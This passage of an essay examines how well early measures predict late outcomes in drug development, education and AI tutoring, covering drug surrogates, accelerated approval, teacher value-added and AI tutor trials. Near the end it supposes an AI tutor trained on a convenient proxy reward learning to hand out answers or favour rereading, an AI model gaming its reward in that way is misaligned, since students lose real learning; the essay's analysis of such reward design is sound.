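Catalini and colleagues, whose formula for the cost of verification includes the verifier's experience, argue that this experience will become scarcer. In their model, people build expertise by doing routine work. If AI does the entry-level work, firms stop training the people who would later have been able to check AI's output. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop. They also describe a Codifier's Curse, in which senior professionals turn their own knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them.

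A cut in junior hiring would take years to reduce the number of experts. Suppose a field has 1,000 experts, each of whom works for 25 years after ten years of training, so that 40 retire and 40 qualify every year. If firms halve their intake of juniors, the number of experts stays at 1,000 for ten years, because enough people are already in training. It then falls by 20 a year until it settles at 500 experts, 35 years after the cut.

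There is some evidence that this process has begun. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in 2025, using American payroll records, that employment of workers in their early twenties had fallen relative to other workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. That fits the prediction that firms will hire fewer juniors, though other causes may have contributed. It can't show that the profession will have worse judges in the 2040s, which is what Catalini and colleagues fear.

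The harm from losing junior work also depends on how much juniors were learning from it. A junior chemist who runs hundreds of laboratory tests gets quick feedback and learns to spot a bad test, but may learn very little about which drugs will win approval, because few drugs reach that point during training. If Kahneman and Klein are right, losing junior work would do the most damage to skills with quick feedback, and less to long-range judgement that was never very good. But experts also use their quick-feedback skills to check slow work, for instance when they notice that a promising result came from a faulty test.

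Catalini and colleagues think simulated practice with AI could speed up training and make up for some of the lost experience. It would let a trainee work through far more cases than a normal career provides. But the simulator would need data on how decisions turn out when their results come late. It could therefore teach a chemist to spot a faulty test much more easily than to pick a successful drug.

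### Scoring old judgements

Researchers can check experts' past ratings against late results without a new wait, because drug companies, venture funds and research funders have kept minutes, scores and memos for decades, and many of the results are now known. Economists have also compared experts' forecasts with the long-run effects of an aid programme in Sierra Leone.

To test experts' judgement, researchers would need ratings and results for rejected cases as well as accepted ones. If experts' scores had a correlation of 0.3 with eventual success across all candidates, about 85 cases would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the link. If the organisation accepted only the top tenth and recorded results only for those, the correlation would fall to about 0.13, because the accepted cases would all have similar scores. Researchers would then need about 475 accepted cases. A fund could look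 up what became of the companies it turned down, but a drug company usually can't find out whether a compound that nobody developed would have succeeded.

The comparison should also include a simple baseline, such as a formula based on the success rate of similar projects. Experts who beat chance but not the formula would add nothing to a model that already had the formula. Researchers should also score each part of a judgement separately, because experts may predict safety problems well but sales poorly. If experts' ratings beat the formula on some kinds of question even ten years ahead, trainers could reasonably use those ratings for such questions instead of waiting for results.

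## Drug development: do early measures predict benefit to patients?

Drug developers have tested early measures against late results more often than people in other professions where results come late, because regulators usually want trials that assign patients to treatments at random. In some of these trials, early measures predicted late results well. In others, a drug improved the early measure but more patients died.

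### From the laboratory to the patient

A cancer drug usually starts with an assay, a laboratory test of whether a compound affects a particular molecule or cell. Researchers give the best compounds to animals, often mice with tumours. If the results are good, they move on to people. Phase I trials mainly test safety and dose. Phase II trials test for early signs that the drug works, such as shrinking tumours or a change in a biomarker (a measurable sign in the body, like LDL cholesterol). Phase III trials compare the drug with the alternative in many more people, ideally by measuring how long patients live.

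The phase figures in the table are from the FDA, the American drug regulator, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The figures for laboratory and animal results come from *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, and the time before phase I comes from *AI in Drug Discovery*.

| Step | What it measures | Time | How often the result holds up or the drug moves on |
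|---|---|---|---|
| Assay | Effect on a molecule or cells | 3 to 6 years, including animal tests | 10 to 25% of preclinical results from leading journals could be reproduced |
| Animal model | Effect on a disease in animals | Included above | About a third of highly cited results carried over to randomized trials in people |
| Phase I | Safety and dose | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase II | Biomarkers, tumour response | Up to 2 years | About 33% |
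| Phase III | Survival or another benefit | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

By these figures, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase I get through phase III. In cancer, fewer than five do, and the three phases take 10.8 years on average, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. Companies drop some drugs for commercial reasons, but nearly all the drugs that failed had looked good in assays and animals.

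### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often leaves damaged muscle that sets off extra heartbeats, and people who have many of these are more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes doctors' reasoning in the 1980s. An extra beat comes before the heart has filled, so the heart pumps poorly, and a run of extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes if untreated. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed extra beats very well, so doctors expected them to save lives.

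The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The investigators first tried the drugs on each person and randomly assigned only those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, so the early measure had already improved for everyone in the comparison. Of these people, 755 continued on encainide or flecainide and 743 got a placebo.

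The investigators stopped giving both drugs in 1989, after a mean follow-up of ten months. In the final count, 63 people had died on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 on placebo (3.5 percent). If the drugs had done nothing, about 26 of the 755 people taking them would have died, so the drugs probably killed about 37 people. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* puts the risk of death from arrhythmia on the drugs at 3.6 times the risk on placebo, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 7.9. A follow-up trial of another drug, moricizine, also ended early because of extra deaths.

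Part of the mistake was to treat a sign of damage as the cause of death. A badly scarred heart produces more extra beats and is also more likely to fail, and suppressing the beats doesn't repair the scar. That would explain why the drugs didn't save lives, but not why they increased deaths. The drugs also slowed the heart's electrical signals, which can make a passing disturbance fatal in damaged muscle. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that people on the drugs had about as many arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply as people on placebo, but were more likely to die of them. Counting extra beats could not show this. This is a real case of the surrogate paradox, because the drugs suppressed the extra beats but increased deaths.

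The philosopher Holman draws a different lesson, and blames the drug industry's financial interests more than reasoning from mechanisms. There did exist warnings in safety data from 1980 and 1985, which had linked flecainide to new arrhythmias, particularly in people with heart disease. These were early measures too, and anyone who had given them as much weight as the data on extra beats would have been more worried.

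Doctors may since have read too much into CAST's late result as well. *Flecainide How and When* notes that many of those who died had weak hearts and poor electrical conduction, and doctors no longer give flecainide to such patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the finding to heart conditions that CAST had never studied. A trial that measures deaths gives a reliable answer for people like those in the trial, but someone still has to judge which other patients are similar enough for the result to apply.

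### Why HIV viral load held up

Viral load, the amount of HIV in a person's blood, has been a much better surrogate. Companies now get approval for HIV drugs by showing that the drugs suppress the virus, without waiting to see who develops AIDS.

The CD4 count was a worse surrogate for the same disease. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a kind of immune cell, and early drugs were judged partly by whether they raised the count. In the Concorde trial, published in 1994, people who started the drug zidovudine immediately had higher CD4 counts than people who waited until they were ill, but after three years they were no more likely to be alive. Zidovudine alone held back the virus only briefly, because resistant strains took over. When doctors later combined three drugs, viral load fell much further and stayed low, and far fewer people developed AIDS or died.

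HIV causes AIDS, whereas extra heartbeats are partly a by-product of a damaged heart. But a plausible mechanism can't fully explain why viral load was the better predictor, since the mechanism in CAST also sounded plausible. Researchers had also compared changes in viral load with changes in illness and death across trials of several kinds of drug, which they could do quickly because untreated patients were dying within a few years. Before CAST, no trial had shown that suppressing extra beats saved lives.

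Even a well-tested surrogate may not predict whether a new kind of drug will help patients. Lowering LDL with statins such as atorvastatin prevents heart attacks. Torcetrapib lowered LDL in a different way and also raised "good" cholesterol, but Pfizer abandoned it in 2006 because more people died on it than on the comparison treatment.

### Cancer drugs approved on early measures

The FDA set up its accelerated approval pathway in 1992, largely because of AIDS. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. The results of these trials provide a record of how well the surrogates predicted benefit.

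Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined 129 drug-indication pairs (one drug for one use) given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023. For 46 of these, companies had had more than five years to confirm the benefit. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) reports that 43 percent of the 46 had been shown to lengthen life or improve its quality. The FDA had nevertheless converted 63 percent of the 46 to regular approval. Because 29 pairs were converted and only 20 had a demonstrated benefit, at least nine conversions rested on other evidence, such as slower tumour growth.

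The other 17 were off the market or unresolved. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that companies had withdrawn 22 percent, and that trials of another 15 percent were still running after a median of 6.3 years. If all seven unfinished trials showed a benefit, the share would rise to at most 59 percent. The 43 percent may also be slightly too high, because Liu and colleagues used published data for those seven drugs, as OncLive notes. A drug without a demonstrated benefit may still work, since a trial can be too small or measure the wrong thing. But a surrogate is a weak basis for training when it leads to a demonstrated benefit in fewer than half of cases after five years.

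Approval itself is often an early measure. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports a study by Shkabari and colleagues of 385 approvals of cancer drugs for adults over 20 years:

| Main evidence for approval | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients lived longer | 40% | 18.7% |
| More time before the cancer grew or the patient died | 36.7% | 32.9% |
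| Tumours shrank | 10% | 42.6% |

Tumour shrinkage is the weakest of these measures as a predictor of survival, since a few resistant cells can regrow after most of the tumour has gone. The share of approvals that relied on trials with no comparison group rose from 12.9 to 37.2 percent. Most of the surrogate-based approvals in recent years were regular approvals, so the company didn't have to run a confirmatory trial afterwards. In about two cases out of five, an AI model trained to win approval for cancer drugs would now be learning to find drugs that shrink tumours.

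The FDA's rules have become stricter on paper. Some companies had not enrolled a single patient in their confirmatory trial more than a year after approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, and in 2022 Congress let the agency require the trial to be underway before approval. Under draft guidance from January 2025, a trial counts as underway if it has a target completion date, has made progress and has started enrolling patients (Sava, 2025). A 2026 draft calls measures of direct benefit "preferred when feasible" and treats surrogates as an alternative (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026)). It also warns that the usual statistical threshold may be too lenient for a drug that initially seemed unlikely to work.

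In 2023 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease in boys, because treated muscle produced a shortened form of the missing protein. Several of the agency's own review teams objected (Clinical Leader, 2026). The confirmatory trial then missed its main target, a score for movement, but in June 2024 the FDA converted the accelerated approval to full approval anyway for boys who could still walk.

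### The defence of early approval

Supporters of accelerated approval argue that patients with a fatal disease may die before a long trial ends, and that many would prefer a good chance of benefit now to certainty later. They do not claim that every surrogate is right. The "reasonably likely" standard implies that some drugs will fail, and if every one succeeded, the FDA would probably be rejecting good drugs. IntuitionLabs reports that BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association, "strongly opposes efforts to restrict access" to therapies approved this way.

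Early approval can benefit patients on average even if more than half of the drugs approved this way don't work. Suppose a new drug has a 43 percent chance of extending patients' lives by six months and a 57 percent chance of shortening them by one month through side effects. Someone who takes it before the confirmatory trial gains two months on average (0.43 × 6 − 0.57 × 1). If the side effects of a useless drug shorten life by four months instead, the average gain falls to about a week. The case for early approval therefore depends heavily on how much harm the useless drugs do, and tumour scans are a poor way to estimate that harm.

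The defence of early approval also depends on how soon failed drugs leave the market. Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, which supports the defence. But the time to conversion to full approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6, so good drugs also waited longer for confirmation. An advantage of early approval for someone training a model is that they can correct the model later, provided the confirmatory trials finish and they go back and use the results.

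### Drugs that nobody develops

Waiting for the late result has its own drawback, because it affects which drugs companies try to develop. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, compare two trials in prostate cancer. One tested a drug in men whose cancer had spread, and took 3 years. The other tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread, and took 18 years, because most of these men live a long time and the investigators had to wait to see who died. A company paid for the short trial and the American government paid for the long one.

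Patents make this worse. An American patent lasts 20 years, usually counted from about the time of invention. If a company could start its trial the day that term began, the 3-year trial would leave 17 years of protected sales and the 18-year trial would leave two. Managers who care too much about the next few years would add to the bias.

Cancer research also has fewer trials for patients who are expected to live longer. Between 1973 and 2011 there were nearly 12,000 trials for patients with cancer that had spread, about 6,000 for patients whose cancer was still confined to one place, and fewer than 500 aimed at preventing cancer. Budish and colleagues found no such pattern in cancers where the FDA accepts surrogates, which allow short trials even when patients survive for a long time. They also found that company-funded research falls more steeply with expected survival than publicly funded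 research does. These findings suggest that a lack of scientific opportunities in early cancers may not be the whole explanation. All six approved drugs for preventing cancer had relied on surrogates or public money.

They estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delay. The figure is rough because it depends on how much research would have moved to early cancers and how productive that research would have been, but it is large enough to make a moderately unreliable surrogate seem worth using.

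The same bias affects any model trained on past trials, because its training data would include thousands of results about keeping very sick people alive for a few more months and hardly any about prevention. An AI company that paid for its own training data would have the same reason to prefer short trials.

### Better tests or more compounds

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) tried to explain why drug development had become so much less efficient. The inflation-adjusted cost of research per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists became able to make and test compounds far faster. Their explanation involves predictive validity, which they define as the correlation between compounds' scores on a test and how those compounds would eventually do in people.

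In their model, every compound has a test score *Y* and a true quality *R*, each measured in standard deviations from the average, with correlation ρ. The expected quality of a compound that scores *y* is

$$E[R \mid Y=y] = \rho\, y$$

Screening more compounds raises the best score only slowly. The best of 10,000 typically scores about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 100,000 about 4.38, so screening ten times as many compounds raises the expected quality of the top scorer by 14 percent. Increasing the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.6 raises that expected quality by 20 percent.

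Suppose one compound in a hundred would make a successful drug. On these assumptions, the chance that the top scorer is one of them is roughly:

| Correlation with results in people | Best of 10,000 compounds | Best of 100,000 compounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 49% | 65% |

Screening more compounds helps a lot when the test predicts benefit to patients well, but hardly at all when it predicts poorly, because the top-scoring compound is then usually one that happens to suit the test. Scannell and Bosley conclude that when successes are rare, raising the correlation between test results and patient outcomes by 0.1 can outweigh screening ten times, or sometimes even a hundred times, as many compounds.

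Few companies would notice that a test with a correlation of 0.6 with results in people was better than one with 0.5. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a company that tried the tests on different drugs would need about 760 drugs with known results in people for each test. In practice, companies mostly check each step against the next, so an assay looks good if it predicts what happens in mice, even if neither predicts what happens in patients. Scannell and Bosley also show that adding a second test can make decisions worse if it agrees closely with the first but poorly with the final result.

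Their explanation for the decline is more speculative. They suggest that tests with high predictive validity lead to good treatments, so companies have little reason to keep working on those diseases and are left with the ones that have poor tests. Their calculations show that this could account for the decline but don't establish that it did. The warning for AI applies even if this explanation is wrong, because a model that generates millions of compounds and picks the best by assay score increases the number screened without necessarily improving the test.

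### What AI has changed

The earliest systematic count of AI-discovered drugs, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), found that 80 to 90 percent succeeded in phase I, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 percent. In phase II, about 40 percent succeeded, which is about average. The phase I figure is based on 21 successes out of 24, according to *Redefining drug discovery*, so the true rate could plausibly be from 69 to 96 percent.

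Newer data show the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared small companies' AI-enabled drugs with other drugs from companies of similar size. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI-enabled drugs succeeded in phase I, a much higher rate than for the other drugs, but phase II success rates were about the same. Too few AI-enabled drugs had finished phase III to analyse. Industry-wide success rates had not changed from the year before.

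*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a sensible explanation. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and stays in the body long enough, and AI has become good at designing such molecules. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on how the disease works. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, doubt even the phase I advantage, arguing that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

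If the advantage is real, it is still useful. If phase I success rose from 50 to 85 percent, while 40 percent of drugs entering phase II and 30 percent of those entering phase III still passed, about ten drugs in a hundred would get through all three phases instead of six. But the failures avoided would be in phase I, where they are cheapest and quickest to discover.

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by November 2026. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. The FDA expects to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients in 16 weeks, against 14 percent for Sotyktu, a rival pill that blocks the same enzyme. Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, used physics simulations and machine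 learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, though its head of research does not think "first AI-approved drug" is the right description.

Zasocitinib's designers aimed at a laboratory measure, how fully the drug blocks its target enzyme. In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, they estimate that it blocks the enzyme by 91 percent over a day, compared with 24 percent for Sotyktu at its usual dose. In this case, the early measure correctly indicated that the drug would help patients. But Sotyktu was already known to clear skin by blocking this enzyme, and clear skin is what patients want, so nobody had to wait years to find out whether a surrogate predicted benefit.

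Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a harder test because AI chose both the molecule and its target, an enzyme called TNIK. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months. In a phase IIa trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. A phase III trial, planned for about 320 patients, began in September 2026, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. AI has saved Insilico time in the laboratory, but researchers still have to follow each patient in the trial for a year.

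Other drugs have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early trial. Recursion's REC-994 showed little effect in trials in patients.

The models behind these drugs learned mostly from laboratory data, with some information from patients. Insilico's target-finding system used genetic and other data from people with lung fibrosis, as well as scientific papers and clinical trial results, according to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*. That may help it choose better targets than assays alone would. But patient data show which features accompany a disease, as extra heartbeats accompanied sudden death, and it takes a trial to find out what happens when a drug changes those features. Nobody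 could have trained these models on the late results of AI-designed drugs, because there were almost none.

Too few AI-designed drugs have finished phase III yet to judge the models. If the true phase III success rate is 30 percent for ordinary drugs and 40 percent for AI-designed ones, about 170 AI-designed drugs would have to finish for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If AI raised the rate to 50 percent, 44 would be enough. At ten completed drugs a year, detecting the larger improvement would take roughly four years and the smaller one 17. The comparison would be fair only if AI companies took on diseases as difficult as everyone else's.

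## Education: do test scores predict adult outcomes?

Schools test their pupils every year, so test scores provide an early measure of teaching. Parents and governments mostly care about later outcomes, such as whether children finish school and earn a decent living. A few researchers have followed children long enough to compare their test scores with these outcomes, sometimes after a lottery had decided who taught them.

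### What kindergarten scores reveal

Project STAR, a class-size experiment, randomly assigned 11,571 pupils in Tennessee and their teachers to classrooms between 1985 and 1989. Chetty and colleagues later found 95 percent of the pupils in American tax records. Among children of similar backgrounds, each extra percentile on the first end-of-year test was associated with about $90 more in annual earnings at ages 25 to 27. But kindergarten scores alone accounted for only 5 percent of the variation in earnings.

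This link doesn't show that better teaching raises earnings, because a child with a quick mind or helpful parents may both score well and earn more. Randomly assigning children to classes avoids this problem. Chetty and colleagues rated each child's class by how well the classmates did on the end-of-year test, compared with other pupils in the same grade at the same school. Children assigned to a class one standard deviation better earned about 3 percent more as adults. Better classes raised earnings by about $76 a year for each percentile they raised scores, though the cause could have been the teacher or the other children. That is not far below $90, so scores were a decent surrogate in this case.

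Test scores captured only a small part of kindergarten classrooms' effect on adult earnings. A class one standard deviation better at raising earnings added $1,520 a year, nearly 10 percent. After accounting for test scores, the standard deviation of classroom effects was still $1,372. Scores therefore explained about a fifth of the variance in those effects, a correlation of a little over 0.4. By the formula Scannell and Bosley used for drug screening, a school that copied its highest-scoring classrooms would get about 40 percent of the earnings gain it would get from copying the classrooms that raised earnings most.

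### Teacher value-added

The STAR researchers saw each teacher with only one class, so they could not separate a good teacher from a good group of children. Economists try to do this with value-added, the average amount by which a teacher's pupils beat the scores that their records would predict. An analyst predicts each pupil's score from earlier scores and background, subtracts the prediction from the actual score, and averages the differences. Since a small class can do well by luck, the analyst then shrinks the average towards zero. In a simple version,

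$$\text{value-added} = \bar r \cdot \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_P^2/n}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average difference, $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of teachers' true effects, $\sigma_P$ is how widely pupils' scores scatter around their predictions, and *n* is the number of pupils. Suppose $\sigma_T$ is 3 points and $\sigma_P$ is 15. A teacher whose 25 pupils average 4 points above prediction gets a value-added of 2. With 100 pupils and the same average, the value-added would be 3.2.

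*Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014) linked school and tax records for more than a million children. Pupils of teachers with high value-added, meaning a large estimated effect on test scores, were more likely to go to college, earned more and were less likely to have children as teenagers. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 percent with an average one for a year would raise a class's lifetime income by about $250,000 in present value, or $10,000 per pupil in a class of 25. In an earlier version, *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers* (2011), having a teacher with value-added one standard deviation higher in a single grade raised earnings at age 28 by only about 1 percent.

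The usual objection is that these pupils were not randomly assigned to teachers. Some parents push for a particular teacher, and some heads give the difficult children to whoever copes best with them. Earlier scores may not reveal these differences. In 2010 the economist Jesse Rothstein found that the method made fifth-grade teachers appear to affect their pupils' progress in fourth grade, which they could not have caused.

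In reply, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff checked their estimates against parents' tax records, which they had not used in their predictions, and found no evidence of bias. They also found that when a teacher with high value-added joined or left a grade, the grade's average score changed by about as much as predicted, which sorting children between classrooms can't explain. Rothstein then repeated this test in North Carolina and found that the pupils' scores from the year before had shifted too, as if the grade had also gained or lost strong pupils. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff answered that such a shift can arise mechanically, because some of the same test data are used to calculate both the value-added estimates and the earlier scores. The effect on test scores has held up fairly well, but the effect on earnings is less certain because it hasn't been tested with comparable random assignment.

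### Better grades now, worse grades later

Random assignment removes Rothstein's worry, but it doesn't make a test score a good surrogate. The clearest evidence comes from the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in required courses and also requires follow-on courses. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) could therefore measure each professor's effect on grades in both the initial and follow-on courses, without losing students who would otherwise have dropped the subject.

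When a professor's students did well in the first mathematics course, they tended to do significantly worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. Students of more experienced and better-qualified professors tended to get lower grades at first and higher ones afterwards. Students' ratings of their professors predicted grades in the current course but predicted grades in the next one poorly. The negative correlation was small, as Orzel points out in *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*, but the study covered over 10,000 students. An academy that promoted professors on first-course grades would have slightly favored those whose students did worse later. A likely explanation is that some professors prepared students for the exam and others taught them the subject, though grades alone can't confirm this.

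Jackson (2018), in *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, looked for an early measure that would predict adult outcomes better than test scores do. He estimated ninth-grade teachers' effects on test scores, and separately on behaviour, measured by absences, suspensions, course grades and whether pupils had to repeat the year. The two kinds of effect were only weakly correlated, so many teachers who were good at one were ordinary at the other. According to Education Next's *Teachers' impact on student behavior matters more for student success*, a teacher at the 85th percentile for raising test scores increased a pupil's chance of finishing high school on time by 0.12 percentage points compared with an average teacher, while one at the 85th percentile for improving behaviour increased it by 1.46 percentage points.

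Some of the behaviour measure's advantage over test scores comes from the choice of outcome. A pupil who repeats ninth grade will rarely graduate on time, so the measure partly captures the outcome it is meant to predict. It would also be easy to manipulate, since a school could reduce suspensions by no longer suspending pupils, and a teacher could raise course grades by marking more generously. Still, Jackson could predict more than twice as much of teachers' longer-run effects by adding these measures to test scores.

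### Effects that fade and come back

Waiting longer can also make test scores less informative. A STAR kindergarten class one standard deviation better than others in its school raised scores by 6.3 percentiles at the end of the year. A year later the advantage was 1.5 percentiles, and by fourth grade it was no longer detectable. Chetty and colleagues used the usual relationship between each grade's scores and adult pay to convert these effects into earnings forecasts. The forecast gain was $588 a year based on kindergarten scores and less than $50 based on fourth-grade scores, while the actual gain was $483.

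So a researcher who waited four more years would have replaced a good forecast with a bad one. A surrogate index might have led to the same mistake. When Chetty and colleagues predicted earnings from children's first STAR scores and their eighth-grade scores together, the eighth-grade scores received all the weight. An index fitted to those records would have predicted almost no benefit from a better kindergarten class, because the class had almost no visible effect on test scores by eighth grade.

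Their tentative explanation is that good classes also teach habits. To teach 20 five-year-olds their letters, a teacher has to get them to sit still and keep trying. Children in other classes soon learn their letters too, so that advantage disappears, but the habits last and employers pay for them. Teachers later rated some of the children on effort, initiative and disruptiveness, and those who had been in better kindergarten classes got better ratings in both fourth and eighth grade. The ratings predicted earnings even among children with the same test scores, but did little to predict later scores. However, ratings were available for less than a third of the children, and the improvement in fourth-grade ratings implied an earnings gain of only $139 of the $483.

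Boston's public preschools show a similar gap between test scores and later outcomes. They admitted children by lottery when too many families applied, and *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston* (Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters, 2021) compares winners and losers among over 4,000 applicants. Preschool raised the share who went straight from high school to college by about 8 percentage points. Children who attended were also more likely to take the SAT college entrance test and less likely to spend time in juvenile detention. Preschool had no detectable effect on state test scores, so a city that judged its preschools by those scores might well have closed them.

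A trial in Tennessee gives reason to doubt that faded effects always come back. The state's preschool programme also had more applicants than places, and researchers randomly assigned 2,990 children from low-income families to an offer of a place or a waiting list. *Effects of the Tennessee Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* reports that, in a subsample of 1,076, the preschool children did better on a set of achievement tests at the end of the year. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior*, followed the full group to sixth grade. By third grade the preschool children had lower scores than the others, and the gap was widest in sixth grade. The preschool children also broke more rules, had worse attendance and received more special education.

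About a third of the comparison children had gone to another preschool or to Head Start, the federal programme, according to Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*. If those programmes were better than the state's classrooms, they could explain some of the harm. Tennessee differed from Boston in behaviour, which got worse in Tennessee but improved in Boston. If the explanation from STAR is right, the Tennessee children will probably not catch up as adults. The oldest are now about 21, so college records could soon provide a first answer.

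### AI tutors

Trials of AI tutors have mostly measured learning over hours or weeks. *StudentBench* (2026), for example, compares AI and human tutors by the change in a student's score from before tutoring to after. A developer could easily use that change as a reward.

Three studies show that students' performance while an AI is helping them, an even more convenient measure, can be badly misleading. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, final version 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some with no AI. All then took a test without AI. These figures are from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. In *Supporting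 or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), 75 students on a course in mathematical proof got an AI helper earlier than 78 others. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (2026), Strömberg, Lei and Wu followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months as they took up AI on their own.

| Study | AI help | Practice or homework | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Ordinary chatbot | 48% more problems correct | 17% lower |
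| Bastani and colleagues | Hints only | 127% more problems correct | No difference |
| *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* | Chatbot and feedback on homework | 2.56 points higher | No significant difference |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Whatever students chose | 18% higher | 20% lower after six months |

The Turkish students were tested in the same session, so that result needed no long follow-up. In China, monthly exam scores fell within six months, but entrance exam scores took about two years to fall by their full amount, 18 percent for college and 24 percent for high school. About 81 percent of AI users finished their homework faster than the quickest non-users, which suggests they had the AI do it. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam results.

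The 20 percent fall in the Chinese figures may well be exaggerated, although its direction agrees with the Turkish trial. It was equal to 1.4 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to about the 8th percentile. Students were not randomly assigned to use AI, and they reported for themselves when they had started. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* suggests that some may have started using AI after their parents left to find work elsewhere, and their parents' absence would have hurt their grades anyway.

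AI tutors carefully designed by teachers or researchers do better. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that they raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to training a tutor on outcomes. Their system estimates how much each student knows and how fast they learn, partly from their conversations with a chatbot. It then simulates sequences of practice problems and chooses the next problem from the sequence that should lead to the best performance. In a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei, all 770 students had the chatbot, and the system chose problems for half of them. That half scored 0.15 standard deviations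 higher on a written final exam taken without AI. Chung and colleagues equate this with six to nine months of schooling, though Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

Even these exams came at the end of the course. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a single session with AI raised test scores, but the gain was smaller one week later. The longest randomized trial, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), lasted two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students used practice software with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches instead of giving answers. Their mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, which is about what the software achieves without AI. The typical student messaged the tutor in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.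 The first year's gain was too small for the trial to show whether it lasted through the summer.

### Training a tutor on tomorrow's quiz

Rewarding an AI tutor for its students' scores on a quiz the next day, taken without AI, would be much better than rewarding it for correct homework. A tutor that handed out answers would lose reward, so it would learn to make students do the work. The overnight gap also matters. Strömberg and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which the psychologists Roediger and Karpicke had students either reread a passage or try to recall it. Five minutes later the rereaders remembered more, 81 percent against 75. After two days they remembered less than the other group, and after a week they remembered 42 percent against 56. A tutor rewarded for quiz scores at the end of the session would therefore learn to favour rereading, which a next-day quiz might prevent.

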